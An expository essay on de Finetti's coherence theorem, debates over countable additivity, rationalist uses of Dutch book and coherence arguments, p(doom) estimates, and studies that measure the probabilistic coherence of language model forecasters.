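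De Finetti seems to have had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Fréchet's proof assumes that frequencies settle at values that add up to 1. He held his position even though, without countable additivity, he could keep only a weaker version of a theorem he had recently proved, that the path of a randomly moving particle has no definite slope at any point. He told Fréchet that he would be very happy to hear a reasonable argument for the usual view.

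### Selling every ticket

Betting seems to supply an argument for countable additivity. If you give probability 0 to each ticket in a countably infinite lottery with one winner, you will charge nothing for a bet that pays 1 if a given ticket wins. An opponent can take this bet on every ticket, and you will certainly have to pay out 1.

In 1999 Jon Williamson gave a general proof along these lines and concluded that anyone who bases probability on betting must accept countable additivity. Easwaran goes through the proof in *Why Countable Additivity?* (2013). Suppose you have priced bets on infinitely many events, exactly one of which must occur. If your prices add up to less than 1, the opponent buys every bet from you, and you pay out more than you took in. If they add up to more than 1, the prices of some finite set of the bets already do, and the opponent sells you that set. If they add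 up to exactly 1, the total price of any set of bets is a weighted average of the stakes. At least one stake is no smaller than this average, so you don't lose if the event it is placed on occurs. Williamson assumes that only a finite amount of money changes hands when you make the bets.

De Finetti knew that an opponent could bet against the lottery in this way. He replied, as *Beyond Finite Additivity* reconstructs it, that the argument is circular because it assumes the package principle for infinitely many bets. If fair bets on infinitely many mutually exclusive events stay fair as a package, then, just as with two events, a single bet that one of them occurs must have the same price as the whole package. This is what countable additivity requires. Conversely, if your prices are countably additive, any infinite package of fair bets has an expected gain of 0, provided your running total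 stays within fixed limits. So assuming that such packages are fair amounts to assuming countable additivity.

The argument for finite additivity faces the same objection, however, because it relies on the package principle for two or three bets. De Finetti accepted the finite principle as an approximation for small stakes. But the seller of all the lottery tickets never owes more than 1, so aversion to large risks can't explain why the infinite package is unfair.

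He could also point out that your expected loss on any finite number of tickets is exactly 0, so you could go on selling tickets one at a time and never reach a package that looks bad. You are certain to lose only if you sell the whole infinite set, and one can reasonably doubt that you must value such a set by adding up the values of its members.

Williamson's argument would also rule out an opinion that almost everyone, including Kolmogorov, allows. Suppose that a dart lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each exact point has probability 0, so you would sell a bet on each point for nothing and then pay out 1 wherever the dart landed. The points are *uncountable*, which means that no sequence can list them all, but Williamson's proof works just as well for them. De Finetti's followers therefore say that countable additivity is an arbitrary place to stop.

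Easwaran avoids this result by borrowing Skyrms's requirement that the opponent offer prices slightly better than fair. For the lottery, the opponent can pay you 1/3 for the bet on ticket 1, 1/9 for ticket 2, 1/27 for ticket 3 and so on. You take in 1/2 and pay out 1. For the dart, the opponent would have to pay you something for each of uncountably many points, and such payments always add up to infinity. The revised argument therefore supports countable additivity and nothing stronger. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but not the charge of circularity.

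The philosopher Vann McGee raised a different difficulty in 1999, when he found an infinite Dutch book against someone whose prices are countably additive. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, describes the bets, which concern when a fair coin first lands tails:

| Bet | You lose | You win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first toss is heads | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 12 if tails first comes on toss 2 |
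| 3 | 12 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 32 if tails first comes on toss 3 |

The later bets continue the pattern. Each bet has an expected gain of 1, but if you take them all, you lose 1 whatever happens. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, you lose 1 on the first bet, win 12 on the second and lose 12 on the third. Pettigrew concluded that exposure to an infinite Dutch book isn't a sign of irrationality, since even the best credences can't avoid it.

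Lopez-Wild replies that we should count only packages whose expected gain is the limit of the expected gains at each finite stage. McGee's package fails this condition, because the expected gains are 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the whole package loses 1. The lottery package fails it too, because your expected gain is 0 after any finite number of tickets, but the whole package loses 1. In 2003 lecture notes, the statistician David Freedman set a stricter condition, that the running total must stay within fixed limits. The lottery package meets it, because you never owe more than 1, but McGee's doesn't, because its prizes grow without limit. Under this condition, only countably additive prices avoid a Dutch book. This answers McGee, but de Finetti could still deny that such infinite packages must be fair.

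### Dubins's example

The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti a more troubling example. One of two mechanisms, A or B, will produce a number, and you think each is equally likely to be in use. Mechanism A produces the number n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while B is a fair infinite lottery and produces each number with probability 0.

Suppose the number is 3. Beforehand, the probability that A was in use and would yield 3 was 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, and the probability that B was in use and would yield 3 was 0. Your probability for A given 3 is therefore 1. The same calculation works for every number. So although you are only 50% sure of A before you see the number, you already know that you will be certain of A afterwards, and that you will be wrong if B is in use.

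A *partition* is a set of events exactly one of which must occur, such as the possible numbers here. A probability is *conglomerable* in a partition if every event's probability lies within the range of its conditional probabilities given the members of the partition. In Dubins's example, all the conditional probabilities of A are 1 but the probability of A is 1/2, so conglomerability fails. Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, note that a probability is conglomerable in every countable partition if and only if it is countably additive, so anyone who accepts the fair lottery must accept failures of conglomerability.

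If your probabilities are only finitely additive, you can know before an experiment that every possible result will raise your probability for a hypothesis to at least a certain level. Critics say that you should then already be that confident. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld called this problem "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in 1996.

Seidenfeld and Schervish also gave a betting version in 1983. In Dubins's example, you sell a bet on A for 0.5. For each number n, you also buy, for 1, a bet on A that is called off unless n comes up. If A is in use, you lose 0.5 on the bet you sold and break even on the bought bet that isn't called off. If B is in use, you gain 0.5 on the bet you sold and lose 1 on the bought bet, so you lose 0.5 in either case.

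De Finetti can again object that this package contains infinitely many bets. But only one of the called-off bets takes effect, so you settle just two bets. If you would change your price for A to match your conditional probability, the opponent needs only two trades. The opponent buys the bet on A from you for 0.5, waits for the number, and sells the bet back for 1.

De Finetti replied that such results are "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He also suggested choosing a limit and, once you have seen the number, betting on A if it is no greater than the limit and on B if it is greater. With a limit of 10, your probability of being right is 1 if B is in use and 1023/1024 if A is in use, or 2047/2048 overall. If you follow your conditional probabilities and always bet on A, it is only 1/2. But this rule seems to make matters worse for de Finetti, because it works by ignoring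 the conditional probabilities, which were supposed to express what you would think after learning the number. The rule also has no best version, because a higher limit is always better.

Howson once concluded that people with such opinions shouldn't update by conditional probabilities. In *Beyond Finite Additivity*, published after his death, he called this "a strategy of despair" and proposed a new rule. If each claim in an infinite sequence has probability 1, the claim that they are all true must too. In Dubins's example, "if n comes up, A is in use" has probability 1 for every n. Some number must come up, so by Howson's rule A has probability 1 from the start. The rule also excludes the fair lottery, since each ticket has probability 1 of losing but they can't all lose. It is weaker than countable additivity, which Howson left as an open question.

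However, Howson's rule does not exclude a slightly modified version of the example. Suppose B yields each number n with probability 2⁻ⁿ/100, and the remaining 99% of its probability is spread as in the fair lottery. Every combination of a mechanism and a number now has a positive probability, so only claims that are true in every case have probability 1, and the rule has nothing to exclude. Seeing any number still raises your probability for A from 50% to about 99%. Someone who finds Dubins's example unacceptable has almost the same reason to reject this one, and needs countable additivity to do so.

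Defenders of finite additivity can reply that everyone has to accept some failures of conglomerability. As Stewart and Nielsen explain, if we treat conditional probabilities as de Finetti did, even countably additive probabilities fail to be conglomerable in some uncountable partitions. Kolmogorov's theory avoids these failures but has anomalies of its own. This reply weakens the objection less than it might seem to, because almost all the events in an uncountable partition have probability 0, and it is unclear what we should believe on learning that such an event has occurred. In Dubins's example every number has a positive probability, so we need only the ordinary multiplication rule to find the conditional probabilities.

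Easwaran has another argument, which doesn't use bets or conditional probabilities. He compares the fair lottery with one that gives ticket n a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Every ticket is more likely to win in the second lottery, so every ticket-holder would prefer it, although each lottery has exactly one winner. Easwaran thinks this is absurd and concludes that the fair lottery doesn't have genuine probabilities. Stewart and Nielsen prove that his principle implies conglomerability, so his argument is unlikely to persuade people who already accept Dubins's example. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* proposes giving up countable additivity for this lottery but keeping it in most applications, as a compromise.

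### Scoring infinitely many forecasts

De Finetti's two criteria, bets and squared error, agree when there are finitely many forecasts. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) shows that they can disagree when there are infinitely many. If you forecast 0 for every ticket in the fair lottery, your total Brier score is 1 whichever ticket wins. A rival who forecasts 2⁻ⁿ for ticket n has a total of about 0.33 if ticket 1 wins, 0.83 if ticket 2 wins and 1.08 if ticket 3 wins, and the total is higher still for every later ticket.

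No other set of forecasts would beat yours in every case. A rival's forecasts must approach 0 to keep the total finite, so the rival gains almost nothing when a late ticket wins and still incurs a penalty for the forecasts on the other tickets. Bets give a different result because you could have avoided the sure loss by refusing to bet, whereas a forecaster has to state some number.

The forecasts in Dubins's example, however, can be improved on whether A or B is in use. Suppose you forecast 0.5 for A, and 1 for A given each number, and we score each conditional forecast only if its number comes up. Your total penalty is 0.25 if A is in use and 1.25 if B is. If you had forecast 0.75 every time, it would have been 0.125 or 1.125, which is better by 0.125 either way. Schervish and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement is possible whenever conditional forecasts for a countable partition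 fail conglomerability, as long as the scoring rules for the different forecasts are similar enough. By this measure, the unconditional forecasts for the lottery are acceptable, and a fault appears only when someone combines such opinions with conditional ones.

### Prices that nobody can calculate

The proof of the coherence theorem for infinitely many events uses the *axiom of choice*, which lets us pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for choosing. Using only the other usual axioms of set theory, we can prove the general coherence theorem from the *Hahn–Banach theorem*, a central result about infinite-dimensional spaces, and vice versa.

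The Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that if a linear function defined on part of a space stays below some bound, it can be extended to the whole space without exceeding that bound. In de Finetti's setting, the function gives your prices for some gambles, the bound is the most that each gamble could pay, and the extension gives a price to every gamble.

The general theorem is *nonconstructive*. It guarantees that suitable prices exist but provides no method for finding them, and any proof of it needs a form of the axiom of choice stronger than the one that allows a sequence of choices, each depending on the last. In the fair lottery, for example, the proportion of the first n tickets whose numbers begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9 as n grows. You could simply choose a price for this set of tickets, but pricing every set coherently would require uncountably many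 such choices that fit together.

None of this affects the finite case, where the opponent can find the losing stakes by arithmetic. An infinite list of events causes no difficulty either, because you can price them in order, always choosing the lower end of the interval of coherent prices. The difficulty begins when there are too many events to list. This seems a weak objection to de Finetti's theory of belief, since nobody has an opinion about every set of natural numbers. But it does bear on his disagreement with Fréchet. If you think a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a line, under countable additivity you have to leave some sets of points without a probability, as Fréchet proposed. Under finite additivity you can give every set a probability, but you can't write down a rule for doing it.

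## What rationalists and AI forecasters take from the theorem

LessWrong is an online forum whose members, often called rationalists, write about good reasoning and the risks of AI. They often use Dutch books to argue that beliefs should behave like probabilities. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines someone who is 60% sure that a coin will land heads and 70% sure that it will land tails. Someone who weighs outcomes by those numbers values a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They will therefore trade one apple for the promise and end up with 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands.

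Yudkowsky also gives the usual version, with a trader who buys and sells bets at one price. He concedes that trading this way is a bad idea in real life, since people who want to bet with you may know something you don't. He treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer argument, which assumes only that you prefer more apples to fewer. Other LessWrong writers answer people who would refuse to bet by treating every decision as a forced choice between bets, which an imaginary bookie settles in utility. This makes the argument relevant to people who never gamble, but it relies on a theory of how people should choose, which de Finetti's theorem doesn't supply.

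### Coherence, updating and utility

Rationalists use arguments like de Finetti's to defend the claims that people should have coherent credences, update them by Bayes' rule, and maximise expected utility, but his theorem is only about coherence.

Under Bayes' rule, when you learn that B is true, your new credence in A should be your old credence in A given B. The theorem covers only prices that you hold at one time, so it doesn't require you to update this way. You could be 90% sure of something at breakfast and 10% sure at lunch, having learned nothing in between, and be coherent both times.

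David Lewis's argument for Bayes' rule needs a second round of betting. Suppose you price rain at kick-off at 0.5 and a home win given rain at 0.6, but once you saw the rain you would price a home win at only 0.4. An opponent sells you two bets. One costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the home team wins, with your money back if it stays dry. The other costs 0.1 and pays 0.2 if it rains. If it stays dry, you get the 0.6 back and lose the 0.1. If it rains, you make 0.1 on the rain, but the opponent buys back the bet on a home win for 0.4, so you lose 0.1 overall. The opponent has to know in advance that your price will fall, so Lewis's argument counts against following a rule other than Bayes', but not against having no fixed rule.

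The case for expected utility rests on a *money pump*, which exploits a person's preferences, whereas a Dutch book exploits their credences. Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then trades the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Someone with coherent credences could still fall for this.

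Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, complains that AI safety writers conflate these arguments. They often cite theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse than an alternative in some respect and better in none. Thornley examines the usual candidates and finds that none proves this. Dutch book theorems don't constrain preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility maximisation from four axioms about preferences, but their theorem is not about exploitation.

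One of the four axioms is *completeness*, which requires that for any two options you either prefer one or are indifferent. Suppose you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't help. You aren't indifferent, because then the extra dollar would have made you prefer the egg. You might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves you a dollar poorer. But Thornley points out that you can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. This policy never requires you to act against your preferences.

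*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses money pumps to defend completeness and the other three axioms of expected utility, but Thornley notes that the arguments for the other three assume completeness. A critic commenting on Thornley's post offered a short theorem about agents that can't be money-pumped. However, the theorem assumed that the agent could put a price on every swap, which presupposes completeness, and it ruled out only circular preferences. Thornley seems to be right that an agent can avoid sure losses without maximizing expected utility. De Finetti also assumed something like completeness when he required people to name a single price for both buying and selling a bet.

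### One-off events and AI catastrophe

Rationalists often ask each other for their *p(doom)*, the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. A p(doom) of 1% is coherent if you give 99% to no such catastrophe happening, and a p(doom) of 90% is coherent if you give that 10%. Coherence also constrains your answers to related questions. For example, you can't give extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100. But both high and low estimates can satisfy all such constraints.

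In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that the estimate rose from 3.38% in about a year. Robins attributes a modest part of the rise to new evidence and most of it to a change of method, having decided that the earlier approach gave too little weight to the direct arguments. Both figures are coherent, and Bayes' rule can't account for most of the change because it covers how to respond to evidence, not how to choose a method.

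In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable past events and no reliable theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters have to guess. Participants in a 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade each other, but the median estimate of the risk of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters.

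Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would help. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%. By their calculation, which assumes that the two answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better one reliably by Brier score. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, but this is still far more than any person will ever answer.

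The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, defends giving probabilities to one-off events that are hard to model, including AI destroying humanity. He argues that a probability doesn't have to describe how much information you have. For example, you might be 50% sure that a fair coin will land heads, and also 50% sure that a bent coin will, if you don't know which way it is bent. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. He argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress.

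Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about the principle, and object only to basing policy on these estimates. De Finetti's theorem supports Alexander on the principle, since its proof doesn't require events to be repeatable. But the theorem can't help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%, and a government needs a better reason than a coherent guess to restrict what people may do. Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a commenter reasonably asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

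One problem is that people outside these circles misread the numbers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that television viewers take a p(doom) as an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, when it measures how strongly someone believes catastrophe will happen. Even a rationalist defence of the number, *In partial defence of p(doom)*, recommends it mainly as a quick way to find out where two people disagree.

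### Arbitrage profit

An opponent can find a Dutch book without knowing how any of the events will turn out, so researchers can use de Finetti's theorem to test forecasts before anyone can score them for accuracy. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar tested AI language models this way in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026).

Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to n events. The opponent chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, which is positive to buy the bet and negative to sell it. The opponent's profit is then

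b₁(E₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Eₙ − pₙ),

where Eᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The opponent wants the stakes that make this profit as large as possible in the worst case, and the sizes of the stakes can add up to at most 1. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. The solution gives the *arbitrage profit*, the largest profit per unit staked that the opponent can guarantee. It is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

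The arbitrage profit also tells you how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Suppose you could make them coherent by moving each probability by at most 0.02. If the opponent's bets were priced at the corrected probabilities, their expected profit would be 0. The actual prices differ from those by at most 0.02, so the opponent can't guarantee more than 0.02 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar show that the opponent can always reach this limit. The arbitrage profit therefore equals the smallest number d such that you can make the forecasts coherent without moving any of them by more than d. (The proof of de Finetti's theorem used ordinary straight-line distance instead.)

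In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return landing in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability given to the whole. An opponent who bets at these probabilities can buy a third of a unit of each part, sell a third of a unit of the whole, and make 0.0111 whatever the stock does. Raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by the same amount makes the forecasts consistent.

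### What the models did

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 *stock-days*, each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be formed from these ranges, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Each question went to a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

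The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At 0.199, making the forecasts for a typical stock-day coherent would require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. But the rankings by arbitrage profit and by Brier score were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings).

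This correlation doesn't make coherence a substitute for accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. The correlation probably arises because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant remarks could make GPT-OSS-120B much less coherent. They added notes from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", or a remark that the person felt optimistic. Most of the notes increased the arbitrage profit, some by a factor of about ten. In one of the worst notes, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. The profit may have risen because the note pulled every answer towards 70%, and an event and its opposite can't both be 70% likely.

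When the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single question, the incoherence almost disappeared, leaving only discrepancies about the size of rounding errors. The model can evidently give coherent probabilities when it estimates them together. 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions, so random variation isn't the main cause of the incoherence. The model seems to work out each answer separately, without a settled set of probabilities. This matters in practice because people usually ask a model one question at a time.

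### Selected checks and repairs

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier tested models with ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke this rule on more than half of the questions at least as badly as a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation.

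Separate checks can miss an incoherence that involves many forecasts at once. Suppose you give each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election that only one can win. Any two of these probabilities add up to 1, so every pair passes, but all three add up to 1.5. The linear program finds every incoherence in the forecasts it covers, but the number of possible cases can grow very quickly. Four ranges on each of four days give 256 cases.

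Paleka and colleagues also found a link between rule violations and accuracy, but its strength and direction depended on the rule. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasts. On questions they generated from news articles, the correlation for the negation rule was −0.36, so models that broke that rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

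They then built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions, adjusts the answers to make them consistent, and reports the adjusted answer to the original question. This made its forecasts more consistent by the rules used in the adjustment, but didn't reliably make them more accurate or more consistent by other rules. Moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones always improves their total Brier score, but it can worsen the score of an individual forecast, so a forecaster that reports only one of the adjusted answers isn't guaranteed to do better. For example, changing 0.6 to 0.5 for both A and not-A lowers the total penalty, but if A happens, the penalty for A alone rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

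In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the arbitrage profit to train models as well as to test them. A developer could generate questions whose logical relations are known and penalise the model whenever an opponent could profit from its answers, without waiting for the outcomes. Andrews stresses that this should only supplement other training, because a coherent model can have terrible beliefs. For example, Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can pass several of their checks by answering 50% to everything.

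Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried this kind of training on a small model. Training reduced the profit from bets on a statement and its negation from about 0.24 to 0.003, but half of the runs produced coherent but useless answers. In some runs the model gave 50% to everything, and in others it became extremely confident regardless of the truth. Adding a penalty for errors on known facts mostly solved the problem, although one of four runs with a larger model still collapsed. Training for coherence therefore seems to work only alongside training for accuracy, which does need known answers.

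### Coherent but absurd

The forecasting company FutureSearch wanted a stricter test, because the best AI forecasters now rarely break simple logical rules. Its *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and of it invading Austria at 7%. These numbers are coherent, since invading Austria is one way of invading such a country. But they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is a 7/8 chance that Austria will be among its targets, which is absurd.

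No opponent can make a Dutch book against this agent, so FutureSearch has to measure inconsistency another way. A language model reviews an agent's forecasts on related questions and changes combinations that make little sense. The company then calculates the size of the changes in percentage points per question. It tested nine agents on questions whose answers were already known, giving them only a frozen copy of the web to work from. The reviewer changed the most consistent agent's forecasts by 0.96 points per question and the least consistent agent's by 2.04, and these two were also the most and least accurate, respectively. Across all nine, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

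The changes also improved every agent's average Brier score by 0.0003 to 0.0031, though only four of the improvements were statistically significant. The gains are small, but FutureSearch notes that 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place in its rankings.

FutureSearch is evaluating its own method here. The method also requires more than logic, because the reviewer has to know something about Russia and Austria to see that 7% is too high for Austria. The reviewer is therefore partly making its own forecast, and an agent that disagrees with a well-informed reviewer will tend to be less accurate, even if its forecasts are consistent with each other. So the correlation may partly reflect the reviewer's skill at forecasting. De Finetti's test avoids this problem because the opponent only needs to know how the events are logically related, but for the same reason it can't be used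 to fault the forecast about Austria.
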